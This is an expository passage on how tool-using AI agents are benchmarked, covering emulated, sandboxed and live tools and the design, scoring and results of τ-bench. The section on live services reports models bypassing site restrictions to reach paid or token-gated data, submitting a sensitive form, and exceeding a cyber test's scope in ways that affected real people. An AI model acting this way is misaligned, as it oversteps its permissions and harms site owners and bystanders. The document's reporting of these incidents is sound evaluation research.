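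In the ordinary planning tasks, by contrast, the models rarely misunderstood the goal. The grader found this error in 0.3% of GPT-5's complete plans, while 16.4% broke a constraint. Because the task description states the goal explicitly, a low rate is expected and is only weak evidence of how well GPT-5 understands people who don't state their goals explicitly.

*Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) builds similar complications into Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which a robot gripper rearranges stacks of blocks. A simulator enforces the rules, and the agent can have a whole plan checked before carrying it out. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, had one attempt at each puzzle. It recognised all ten impossible puzzles but sometimes called a solvable one impossible. In each of the other categories, it solved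 six to eight of the ten puzzles.

It did worst when it could see only the top two blocks of each stack. Here too the agent lacks information, but only about the hidden blocks, which it can uncover by moving the ones on top. It always knows which arrangement the user wants. Jobs and colleagues leave the study of ambiguous and incomplete instructions to future work.

### What designers gain

With artificial tools, a designer can change one property of a task and keep the others fixed. Maekawa and colleagues showed the effect of depth by generating tasks that all required ten functions but arranged them differently. Real tasks would rarely allow such comparisons. The designer can also make the tasks harder as models improve. When tasks required 40 functions, GPT-5 solved fewer than 10% of them, even when all the distractors were disconnected.

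FuncBenchGen generates its functions and values at test time, so the agent can't have memorised the answers, but it may have practised the same kind of puzzle. *ToolVerse* (2026) creates training tasks from similar graphs. A language model works out which tools depend on which others, and paths through the resulting graph become long tasks for an agent to learn from. A model trained this way could improve more on FuncBenchGen than at real work.

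Scoring is also exact and takes little effort, whereas tasks based on real services need a lot of human work. For *ComplexFuncBench* (2025), which uses 43 functions from Booking.com, GPT-4o drafted 1,000 examples to help human annotators, but the drafts contained severe errors in the values and the order of calls. In FuncBenchGen, the correct order and values come from the graph itself, so researchers can find in the log where an agent first departed from them. Maekawa and colleagues discovered the benefit of restating earlier values when they investigated such errors.

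Some evidence suggests that better planning also helps when a user is present. Sun and colleagues had three models draft plans for 200 tasks from τ²-bench, which includes a simulated user, and then revise them after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro. Following the revised plans instead of the first drafts raised the average reward by 0.03 to 0.07. This supports the view that poor plans hold agents back, although part of the gain may have come from the abilities of Gemini 3 Pro, which is a stronger model than the three it criticised.

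### The hotel, the tour and the taxi

Maekawa and colleagues also argue that many real uses of tools have the same structure as their graphs, and that FuncBenchGen preserves "the essential challenge" of working out how functions depend on one another from their descriptions. Their example, taken from *ComplexFuncBench*, is a traveller who wants a sightseeing tour near her hotel tomorrow and a taxi an hour after it ends. The agent has to find the hotel's location, search for tours nearby, keep those available tomorrow, and reserve the taxi for the right time and place.

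The claim is correct about the order of the calls. The agent can't search for tours near the hotel until it knows where the hotel is, and it can't time the taxi until it has chosen a tour. It also has to carry the right location and time from one call to the next, which is just what FuncBenchGen tests. But if this were a real traveller, the agent might need to learn a good deal more from her:

| Step | What the traveller might still have to say |
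| --- | --- |
| Find the hotel | Which one, if she is staying at several during the trip |
| Search for tours | What she would like to see, and how far she is willing to go |
| Keep those available tomorrow | How many people are coming, what time suits them, what they would pay, and whether another day would do |
| Reserve the taxi | Where it should take them, what kind of car they need, and what to do if the tour runs late |

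A few of these gaps, such as a missing taxi destination, would stop the agent, but most would not. The agent could take the first tour on the list and book a taxi back to the hotel, and every call would succeed. Each function in FuncBenchGen has one correct number as its output, but a search for tours may return a dozen that fit the request, and somebody has to choose. The annotators of *ComplexFuncBench* had a task called "API response disambiguation", presumably because a test with a single right answer needs someone to settle such choices in advance.

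In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a simulated traveller has several requirements for her taxi alone. She ranks car models by preference, and she wants the taxi exactly one hour after the time of her train booking or, if no train was available, two hours after the time of an earlier taxi. Her instructions are to mention one preference at a time, so the agent learns them only through conversation.

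Some questions in the table would not be worth her time. The agent has to judge which ones are, and FuncBenchGen doesn't test that judgment. The request needs only four steps, and a current agent would probably get their order right. It is more likely to choose a tour she doesn't enjoy.

A designer could add the traveller to the graph as a function that returns her favourite kind of tour, and make the search function require that value as an input. This would test whether an agent asks for a fact she already knows, but it would be easier than handling a real request, because the list of functions would reveal that the preference matters and where to get it. With a real request, the agent has to realise that the traveller would want to make a choice that the agent could make without her. The function could also handle a trade-off if its reply depended on the tours and prices the agent had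 shown her. It would work least well for a wish she hasn't formed yet, because it would have nothing to return.

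## Emulated, sandboxed and live tools

A search for tours near a hotel returns whatever local companies offer, which gives the agent more to deal with than a three-digit number. Emulated, sandboxed and live tools can all produce such a reply, but they differ in how closely they follow the service's behaviour and in what happens when the agent makes a mistake.

### Replies written by a language model

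ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues presented in 2023, is an early example of a benchmark with invented tool replies. It tests how agents behave when a careless call could do damage. Because a language model simulates the tools, a test in which an agent could empty a bank account needs no working banking system and puts no real money at risk.

*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) builds on ToolBench, an older benchmark whose agents called a large collection of live online services. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write new calls to these services, and only 44.4% succeeded. Most of the others failed because the service was no longer available. If failures were independent, both services needed for a two-service task would be working only about 20% of the time. When the researchers reran four of the original agents, all scored lower than ToolBench had reported months earlier.

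Besides broken tools, ToolBench had a scoring problem. It counted an attempt as a pass whenever its judge, GPT-3.5, considered the task unsolvable. In one run of 200 tasks, the judge rated only 17 answers as solved, yet the pass rate was 50.5%. Guo and colleagues therefore replaced the judge as well as the tools. They used three stronger models to select the 765 solvable tasks from ToolBench's 1,100, and GPT-4 Turbo to grade the answers.

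The new server first looks for a stored reply to exactly the same call. If it has none, it tries the live service. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply, using the tool's documentation and up to five stored replies from the real service. The server saves whatever comes back, so the next agent to make the same call gets the same answer. When the researchers disabled half of the working tools, the agents' scores barely changed, whereas the same kind of failure had lowered them sharply without the new server. The stored replies covered about 97% of the calls made by the agents whose earlier runs had helped to fill the store, but only 76% to 91% of those made by agents using newer models.

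To test whether the simulated replies were realistic, Guo and colleagues took 70 tools and showed three people the real and the simulated reply to the same call, asking which looked more like a real one. The judges often couldn't decide, and when they could, they chose the simulated reply more often. One person also checked 50 simulated replies and found that 90% reasonably followed the documentation.

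These checks measure plausibility, as the researchers intended. They argue that a simulator asked for today's weather needs to return a reasonable temperature, not the true one. This works when each call stands alone, but less well when replies have to agree with one another. If an agent finds a flight for $180 and books it, the receipt shouldn't show $240.

Later work from the same group suggests that plausible replies can still distort a benchmark. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on about 95,000 requests and replies, mostly from live services, then compared its replies with what the services had returned. They used BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100.

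| Calls | GPT-4o as simulator | Trained simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To services in the training data | 10–15 | 74–86 |
| To new services, when the real call succeeded | 13 | 36 |
| To new services, when the real call failed | 11 | 90 |

The trained model did far better, but it was much less accurate on successful calls to services it had not seen. Two replies can give the same facts in different words, so a low BLEU score isn't always a serious fault. The researchers therefore also ran the same agents with live services, with services simulated by GPT-4o, and with services simulated by the trained model. The agents scored about as well with the trained model as with the live services, and much worse with GPT-4o. The 2024 simulator was a different model that could copy from real replies, so it may have done better than GPT-4o did here. Still, a person checking replies one at a time can't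 tell whether a simulator will change an agent's score.

### Why Gecko looked up the reservations

Gecko adds a memory, a short written summary of the task's state such as "apples in cart: 3". When an agent calls a tool, fixed rules check the call's format and a language model checks its meaning. A language model then writes the reply and updates the summary, so that removing an apple leaves two. In tests, the rules caught every format error, but the models caught only 63% to 71% of errors of meaning, such as entering "Apple Inc." where a tool expects the stock symbol AAPL. When an error goes uncaught, the agent gets a plausible reply to a call that a real service might have rejected.

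The agent first rehearses a plan in the simulation, gets criticism from a judge model and tries again, up to three times. It then carries out the task with the benchmark's own tools, using the successful plan as a guide.

On τ²-bench, the researchers simulated only the calls that change data and ran read-only calls on the benchmark's own database, because a simulator would have to guess what the database contains. To change a passenger's flight, for example, the agent has to look up her reservation. The lookup tool's description may say that reservations have a fare class, but not that this passenger holds a basic economy ticket. A simulator might guess that her ticket is flexible, and the agent would then rehearse a change that the airline's policy forbids. Real lookups don't change the database, so the agent can repeat them freely. The reply to a cancellation is fairly easy to simulate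 once the agent has read the reservation. Six of the 12 airline tools and six of the 13 shop tools are read-only.

This arrangement can produce contradictions. For example, after a simulated cancellation, the database still lists the reservation as active, so an agent that looks it up again may get a reply that conflicts with the earlier one.

The evidence that Gecko's simulated tools behave like real ones is indirect. *Gecko* reports how well a judge model could tell successful attempts from failed ones on multi-step tasks from another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The judge recognised 96.7% of the successful attempts when it saw replies from the benchmark's tools and 91.3% when it saw simulated replies. It recognised 87.5% of the failures in both cases. These rates are a loose measure of how closely the simulated tools match real ones, because a judge can reach the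 right verdict from a reply that is wrong in its details.

Rehearsal raised GPT-4o's average success rate on τ²-bench from 54.2% to 60.7%, and GPT-5.5's from 85.5% to 87.9%. The final attempts used the benchmark's own tools, so a lenient simulator can't explain the gains. They are little evidence of how a fully simulated τ²-bench would work, though, because every lookup during rehearsal had returned the benchmark's actual data. The researchers warn that Gecko is no substitute for arbitrary real tools, and that its replies may be wrong for airline reservation systems, for example.

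### Rebuilding the account behind a call

Personal applications have even more hidden state. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built *MCP-Persona* to test agents on simulated versions of Slack, Instagram, the workplace platform Lark and similar services, because they couldn't publish a benchmark that ran on people's private accounts. They set up test accounts and recorded how the live applications replied to valid and deliberately faulty calls. A language model then wrote Python code to imitate the recorded behaviour and store changes to made-up account data.

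*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based simulators, distinguishes having a language model work out each new state from having it write a program once that computes each new state. The program may be wrong, but it is usually wrong in the same way each time, so a designer can find the fault and fix it.

To check such a program against the live application, the simulated account must start with the same relevant data as the real one. If a recorded call added a meeting to a calendar that the simulated account lacks, the simulator will return an error even if its rules are perfect. Wang and colleagues therefore took 50 recorded interactions with Lark, worked out what the account must have contained before each one, and loaded that state into the simulator. They then compared the outcomes with those of a simulator based only on the documentation.

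| What Lark did | Code based on recordings agreed | Simulator based on documentation agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the call (25 cases) | 23 | 12 |
| Rejected the call (25 cases) | 24 | 17 |

The simulator based on documentation reached 58% agreement, compared with 94% for the other. It rejected more than half of the valid calls, often because it applied restrictions that Lark doesn't have. Its replies were also less like the real ones, with a BLEU score of 23 compared with 74.

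The 50 cases all come from one application, and with so few, the better simulator's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. Restoring the state also deliberately removes one kind of error. The figure measures how well the code follows Lark's rules when it has the right data, but not whether the benchmark's made-up accounts resemble real ones.

### Predicting replies after a change

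Whether a call succeeds is also easier to predict than what it returns. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tested how well language models predict the exact reply. The benchmark is about coding agents, which alter running software and then act on how they expect it to behave, but a language model that simulates a tool has to make the same kind of prediction.

Each of the 255 scenarios in Zhang's benchmark gives the model the full source code of a small service, such as a bank ledger or a booking system, along with some earlier calls and replies. Zhang then changes the service by editing one piece of its code or overwriting some of its stored data. The model has to predict the replies to 40 further calls, and the correct answers come from running the changed service. In one scenario, the edit makes a rate limiter (a program that restricts how often a user can make requests) reject any request of size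 1. The model has to predict those rejections and the lower counts that appear in some later replies because the rejected requests no longer add to the total.

Most replies stay the same after the change, so a program that ignored it completely would still get 75.7% of them right. Zhang's main score therefore covers only the 2,476 replies that the changes affected. These are the ranges for the four models that Zhang tested, which include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash:

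| Replies to earlier calls after the change | Exact predictions of affected replies |
| --- | --- |
| The model sees the correct ones | 54.3–61.7% |
| The model sees none | 23.2–29.0% |
| The model sees its own predictions | 24.8–33.2% |

The last condition is the closest to an emulated tool, which can rely only on outputs it made up earlier. The models typically made their first mistake by the second or third call. Only DeepSeek completed any scenarios without a mistake, and only three of the 255. Yet 69% to 88% of the models' predictions about whether a call would succeed were correct. Checking only for success or failure would therefore miss many wrong balances and dates.

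Small error rates also matter in long tasks. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, simulators can predict single steps in some simple text environments with about 99% accuracy. If errors at that rate were independent, about a third of 40-call sequences would contain at least one error.

The scores in *CTE-Bench* probably understate what current models can do, because three of the four models ran without extended reasoning and a reply with one wrong field counts as a complete miss. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek's score rose from 62.3% to 81.1% when it was given the correct earlier replies, but only from 24.6% to 34.5% when it wasn't, so keeping track of the state was still the hard part. A benchmark designer who has the tools' code can avoid this problem by running it, as sandboxed benchmarks do. For tasks with many dependent calls, that seems better than relying on a language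 model to track the state.

### What live services cost

Connecting the agent to the real service avoids simulation errors. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) attributes the widespread use of simulated tools to unstable real interfaces, and presents MCP as a stable alternative. A common interface should make tools easier to connect, but companies can still change their prices, search results or services.

This drift makes scores hard to compare even when every tool works. Suppose the task is to book the cheapest flight to Seattle. An agent tested on Monday and another tested on Friday see different fares, and the answer that the designer stored last month may be wrong for both. The scoring program then has to look up the current answer, or the designer has to avoid questions whose answers change. Drift also affects measures such as pass^k, which require the agent to face the same task on each attempt.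 On a live site, the first attempt may take the last cheap seat and so change the task for later attempts.

Live services may also charge fees or limit the number of calls, and a designer who tests personal applications has to create and maintain accounts. Guo and colleagues needed 200 calls to each available service to collect data for their trained simulator, but they could then run it without paying for the services again.

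The most serious problem with live tools is that they can cause real harm. A message or form sent by mistake on a live site reaches somebody, even during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described a number of cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found to be minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic also suspended live web access for its internal evaluations.

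Gecko separates lookups from changes on τ²-bench. A test that ran lookups live and simulated changes would be safer, but the cases of restricted data show that some risk would remain. An agent that fetches a page may change nothing on the site and still obtain something it had no permission to see.

In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time, but no longer is. This behaviour is far more likely in a test of hacking ability than in a travel-booking task, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary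 tool benchmarks. The incident does show how much a designer may have to supervise once the tools are live.

### Live tools with a finished request

Even with live tools, an agent may have nothing to find out about the user. In the experiment that compared live services with simulated ones, the researchers gave GPT-4o two to five tools at a time and had it write requests that would use them. They then removed requests that were unsolvable or for which a service had failed, which left 158. The live services returned real replies, but the requests were written to fit the tools rather than to meet a person's needs, so there were no unstated wishes for the agent to discover. The filter would probably also have removed any request that lacked an important detail.

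MCP-Universe, the benchmark by Luo and colleagues, has live tools but no user the agent can question. The agent can get the correct distance between two towns from a live map, but it can't ask a traveller how far she is willing to drive or what her budget is. According to a comparison of benchmarks by Wang and colleagues, MCP-Universe also lacks personal context, so the agent can't infer her budget from past bookings. To be fair, the benchmark has to either state the budget in the request or accept answers that fit any budget, so the agent gains nothing by considering what she can afford.

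The requests in MCP-Persona are less complete, although its personal applications are emulated. Wang and colleagues removed details that people tend to leave out, such as a colleague's user ID. In one task, the user wants to send a supervisor a polite message explaining a health condition and asking for leave, but doesn't name an application. The account data include the supervisor's Lark ID. One agent didn't look for it and sent the message through a different application, to a recipient it had made up.

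This is a useful test of whether an agent investigates before it acts, and the models in the main comparison did badly. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, earned an average of 39% of the available credit per task. But the agent can work out the missing details, such as a supervisor's ID, from the account, and human annotators checked that every task was solvable and unambiguous. The agent never has to learn a preference that only the user could tell it, such as how much to say about an illness or whether she wants to see a draft first.

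A designer could test that kind of judgment without live tools, using an emulated message service and a user who can answer questions and react to drafts. For other requests, the quality of the tools matters more. The passenger who would accept a seven o'clock departure at half the price can only make that choice if the agent shows her believable fares. If a language model generates the fares, they may be lower than any airline would offer, or change between the search and the booking. She might then reject a plan that the agent had chosen well. A sandboxed database at least keeps the price fixed, so it is a reasonable compromise for testing conversations about trade-offs, provided that its author has included realistic ones.

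## How τ-bench turns a customer's request into a test

τ-bench makes this compromise, and adds a simulated customer whom the agent can question. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released the benchmark in June 2024 and has extended it several times since.

### The parts of a task

Yao and colleagues built the database first. They used GPT-4 to write a program that generates the entries at random, then fixed the program's bugs. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 50 types of product. Each type comes in several versions, such as an office chair in black fabric for $514.34 or in red mesh for $544.29. The airline has 300 flights between 20 American cities.

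The agent reaches this data only through Python functions, 15 for the shop and 13 for the airline. Seven of the shop's functions change the database, six look things up, and the other two are a calculator and a transfer to a human. The functions do a fair amount of checking. For example, the exchange function returns an error if the order hasn't arrived, if the new item is a different type of product or out of stock, or if the customer's gift card can't cover the price difference.

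The agent also gets a written policy, which it can see throughout the task. Before changing anything in the shop's database, the agent must identify the customer by email address or by name and postcode, list the details of the change and get an explicit yes. The functions enforce some of the rules but leave others to the agent. For example, the airline's policy forbids changing a basic economy ticket, but its software doesn't prevent it. Without the policy, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense.

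A language model plays the customer, following a short paragraph of instructions that the agent never sees. The instructions describe who the customer is, what she wants and how she behaves. The original benchmark used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which could read its instructions and the conversation so far, but not the agent's tool calls. The conversation ends when the customer sends a stop marker, and the agent can take at most 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls.

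Each task has an answer key that lists the correct changes to the database and any facts the agent must tell the customer.

### The same thing in symbols

Formally, a τ-bench task is a POMDP, the kind of decision problem that Boutilier used for finding out people's preferences. The state has two parts:

s = (s_db, s_user)

Here *s_db* is the content of the database, and *s_user* is the customer's instructions together with the conversation so far. At each step, the agent either calls a tool or sends a message. A tool call affects only the database:

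T_db(s_db, a_db) = (s′_db, o_db)

This function is deterministic, which means that the same call on the same data always has the same effect and returns the same reply *o_db*. A message affects only the customer's side, and her reply *o_user* is random, because a language model samples it:

(s′_user, o_user) ~ T_user(s_user, a_user)

The agent sees neither the database nor the instructions, and has to learn about both from the replies. When the conversation ends, it receives the reward

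r = r_action × r_output

*r_action* is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and *r_output* is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required fact. Each is otherwise 0. The scoring program multiplies them, so the agent has to get both right.

τ-bench's definitions don't allow the customer to change her mind. The new state *s′_user* is the old one with more conversation added, so the instructions inside it stay the same throughout. The researchers also wrote the answer key before the conversation began, so the agent's messages can affect what the customer says but not which outcome counts as what she wanted.

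### Mei Davis and her water bottle

Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a shop customer called Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. If she can only make the return or the exchange, her instructions are "you prefer to do whatever saves you most money", but she wants to know how much each option would save. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief.

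The agent finds her account from her name and postcode, then looks up the order. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, and the software enforces this through the order's status. A return changes the status from "delivered" to "return requested", and the exchange function rejects any order that isn't marked "delivered". Whichever request the agent handles first therefore rules out the other. Yao and colleagues adopted limits like this one partly to keep the tools simple, and a real shop might well let her do both.

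The agent now has to work out how much money each option would get Mei back. Returning the bottle gets her its full price, $54.04. For the exchange, the agent must find the cheapest available version of both the bed and the chair and add up the price differences, which come to $41.64. It tells Mei both figures, and she chooses the return, which saves her $12.40 more. After she confirms, the agent refunds her credit card.

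Mei's instructions don't mention a refund method. The policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, so the outcome is unique only if she has no gift card on file, which is presumably the case.

Here is how the scoring program would treat some other ways of handling the request:

| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives both savings, gets a yes and returns the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
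| Returns the bottle at once and never works out the other saving | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives both savings, then makes the exchange | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives both savings, then returns the bottle without waiting for a yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an agent returns the bottle before noticing the conflict, the database still ends up in the right state by luck, and only the missing $41.64 reveals the mistake. An agent that doesn't wait for confirmation breaks the policy but still receives the full reward. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but is not sufficient for a good conversation.

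A real customer would negotiate based on her preferences. She might keep the bottle because she uses it every day and would rather have it than an extra $12.40. She might care only about the chair, or get annoyed and ask for an exception. In the benchmark, she decides by checking that $54.04 is more than $41.64.

The test preserves the agent's half of the negotiation fairly well, since the agent has to notice the conflict, calculate the savings and report them. But the policy forbids "subjective recommendations or comments", so the agent would have to decline if Mei asked which option it would choose. The customer's half is reduced to a rule written before the conversation began. The figures determine which option Mei picks under that rule, but they can't make her reconsider it.

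### Only one right ending

The researchers wanted each task to have only one possible outcome. They drafted the customer's instructions, had an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo attempt the task, read the transcript, rewrote anything that had allowed a different result, and tried again. For the shop, they then had the same agent attempt every task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved. They acknowledge that tuning the instructions with one agent may have introduced some bias.

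In exchange, τ-bench is cheap to run and needs no human judge. In 2024, one attempt at a shop task with GPT-4o as the agent cost about $0.61 in model fees, including $0.23 for the simulated customer. Paying a person to play Mei Davis 40 times would have cost far more, and that person would probably have got bored and started improvising.

The agent still has to get facts from the customer, such as which order she means or why she is cancelling. τ-bench tests this properly, because asking a good question can change the reward from 0 to 1. But it doesn't test whether the question was worth the customer's time. An agent that asks ten pointless questions and then does the right thing gets the same reward as one that asks only what it needs, unless the extra questions use up its allowed actions.

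A task can include a trade-off only if its author can turn it into a rule. In another shop task, the customer wants to exchange her lamp for a less bright one, and prefers an AC adapter to battery or USB power. This ranking works because the author has seen the shop's whole inventory and knows which lamp the customer will end up choosing. The passenger tempted by a cheap seven o'clock flight could also be given a rule, such as accepting an early start if it saves her at least $100. But the simulated passenger would then know what saving she required before she saw any fares, whereas a real passenger wouldn't.

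τ-bench has to leave out wishes that the customer hasn't formed yet, because nobody can write down the correct final database for a customer who doesn't know what kind of trip she wants.

The requirement that each task have only one correct outcome also limits which customers τ-bench can include. Someone who would be equally happy with either of two flights has two correct outcomes, so the task's author has to drop her or give her a preference she doesn't have. The remaining customers are unusually decisive, so a high score is good evidence that an agent can serve people who know what they want, but little evidence of how it would treat everyone else.

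### Success on every attempt

A shop that gets the same request from hundreds of customers needs an agent that handles it correctly every time, and pass^k measures how often an agent manages that over *k* attempts. Suppose an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and succeeds in *c* of them. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, then

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

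An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds:

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Take a single task on which the agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts. There are 28 ways to choose two of the eight attempts. Both succeeded in 15 of these pairs, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54. Both failed in just one pair, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 0.96. The two measures move apart quickly as *k* grows:

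| k | pass^k | pass@k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Counting pairs avoids the bias in the simpler method of squaring the success rate, which gives 0.56 for two attempts. Because the rate is estimated from a few attempts, its square is slightly too high on average.

pass@k makes sense for programming, where someone can run several drafts and keep the one that works. A customer whose reservation the agent has wrongly cancelled doesn't have that option.

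GPT-4o solved 61.2% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task were equally hard, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. An agent that always solved the same quarter of the tasks and never any others would also have a pass^8 of 25%, so judging whether an agent is erratic also requires its pass^1 and preferably its success rates on individual tasks.

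The database and the customer's instructions are the same in every attempt. The researchers set the agent's sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 and left the customer's at 1, so most of the variation probably came from how GPT-4 phrased the customer's messages. pass^k therefore measures whether an agent copes with different wordings of one request from one simulated customer, whereas real customers with the same request would differ in more than their wording.

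### GPT-4o's failures in 2024

Yao and colleagues tested 12 models, with at least three attempts per task. GPT-4o was the best in both settings:

| Model | Shop | Airline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.2% | 34.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 10.8% |

These scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the analysis of what went wrong is still useful, because it shows what sort of difficulty the benchmark contains. The researchers read one GPT-4o attempt at each of the 115 shop tasks. Forty had failed. In four of them, the fault lay in a typo or an ambiguity in the customer's instructions, despite all the rewriting. The other 36 were the agent's own:

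| Failure | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right kind of call, wrong details | 12 (33.3%) | Chooses the wrong lamp |
| Wrong decision | 9 (25.0%) | Exchanges one item when the customer has two, which blocks the other |
| Wrong or missing information | 8 (22.2%) | Leaves out a tracking number |
| Request only partly resolved | 7 (19.4%) | Corrects the address on one order and doesn't check the others |

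Most of these errors involve the database and the rules. In the lamp example, the customer had a clear preference, but GPT-4o failed to find the one lamp that satisfied it. The simulated customer then approved the wrong lamp without checking its features. A careful human customer might have caught the mistake, but as Yao and colleagues point out, many real customers wouldn't, and the agent should be able to handle them.

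By contrast, a single question would have prevented the failure with the customer who had two items. She had mentioned wanting to exchange "a couple of items", and under the policy, the agent must have the customer confirm that she has listed everything before it uses up her one exchange. Nobody has sorted the 36 failures by whether a question would have helped, so it's hard to say how common such cases were.

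### Banking, voice and repaired tasks

τ²-bench, which came out in June 2025, added a telecom helpdesk where the customer has tools of her own, so that the agent sometimes has to talk her through a repair, and its experiments included a comparison without a user. In March 2026, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement introduced the current version, with a banking test, a voice test and corrections to the older tasks.

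Many of the corrections came from outside Sierra, particularly from an audit at Amazon and contributors at Anthropic. They removed wrong answers from the answer keys and ambiguities from the instructions. The original authors had been too optimistic about having found all of these problems. Scores from before and after the corrections are not comparable, even for the same airline or shop.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced the banking test. It replaces the short policy with 698 documents about a fictional bank's products and procedures, which the agent has to search. The agent starts with 14 tools and can call each of another 51 only after finding it in the documents. An average task requires between nine and ten tool calls and information from about 19 documents, and the longest requires 33 calls.

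In one of the 97 tasks, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects any increase while a dispute is pending, so an agent that handles the requests in the order she makes them will fail. In another task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules and the card's transaction history require the agent to cancel it instead.

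Shi and colleagues have a neater way to ensure that each task has one right outcome. They wrote the documents from a structured table of products, so they can state a request as a set of conditions and check it against the table. If exactly one savings account pays less than 3% interest, charges no overdraft fees and accepts early direct deposits, that account is the only correct answer for a customer who asks for those features. Two reviewers who had not worked on the tasks also checked every one.

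The simulated customers respond to the agent a bit more than Mei Davis does. Each follows conditional rules that depend on what the agent does, and GPT-5.2 generates the rest of their behavior. For example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, she reports that she has just found one in a jacket pocket, and the agent has to adapt. But her discovery is a fact about a card, not a new preference, and the author scripted both the discovery and the correct response.

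At launch, the best score was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. Even when the researchers gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score was 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers then had language models explain the failed attempts and grouped the explanations. About 23% of the failures involved poor searching or unjustified assumptions, which often occurred together. For example, one customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus without saying what type of account she means. Many agents assumed she meant credit cards and never looked at other types of account.

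That is a failure to deal with an underspecified request, and it's good that the benchmark can detect it. But the agent doesn't have to ask her anything here, because it can look up the bonuses for every type of account and give her the highest. The banking tasks are harder than the airline ones mostly because of the bank's paperwork, so a drop from 80% on the airline tasks to 50% on the banking tasks doesn't mean that the banking customers are harder to understand.

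The voice test in Sierra's *𝜏-voice* uses 278 tasks from the text benchmark, with the same tools, policies and scoring, and changes only how the customer communicates. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's lines, and speech software reads them out in a variety of accents, with street noise and a poor phone connection added. The caller and the agent can interrupt each other. Many calls fail at the start because the agent mishears a name or an email address and can't identify the caller.

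Since the voice and text tasks are identical, any gap between the scores of comparable models reflects the difficulty of talking and listening. The best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text agents. The simulated caller interrupts the agent and so behaves more like a person on the phone than the user GPT-4 played in text, but her goal is still fixed in advance.

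### Scores in late 2026

Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* update reported that by May 2026, leading models routinely scored above 80% on the older airline, shop and telecom tests. On the banking test, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. One difference between strong and weak agents was that weaker ones would make all the right changes and then add something nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a replacement card. Comparing databases catches this, because any extra change makes the final database wrong.

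The most recent banking scores come from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led its *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* ranking with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. These scores differ by less than one task out of 97, which is too small a gap to rank the three models. It seems clear that the best score has roughly doubled since March.

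| Test | Best model listed | Score | Simulated customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original shop tasks, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61.2% | GPT-4 (June 2023) |
| Original airline tasks, 2024 | GPT-4o | 35.2% | GPT-4 (June 2023) |
| τ³-bench banking, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | GPT-5.2, low reasoning |
| τ³-bench voice, April 2026 | Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 67% | GPT-4.1 |
| τ³-bench banking, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | Not named |
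| τ³-bench banking, December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Not named |

The choice of simulator, shown in the last column, could change the scores even with the same agents, because a customer who is more talkative or follows her instructions more exactly makes the agent's job easier. If a leaderboard doesn't name its simulator, small differences between its scores and another leaderboard's are not worth interpreting.

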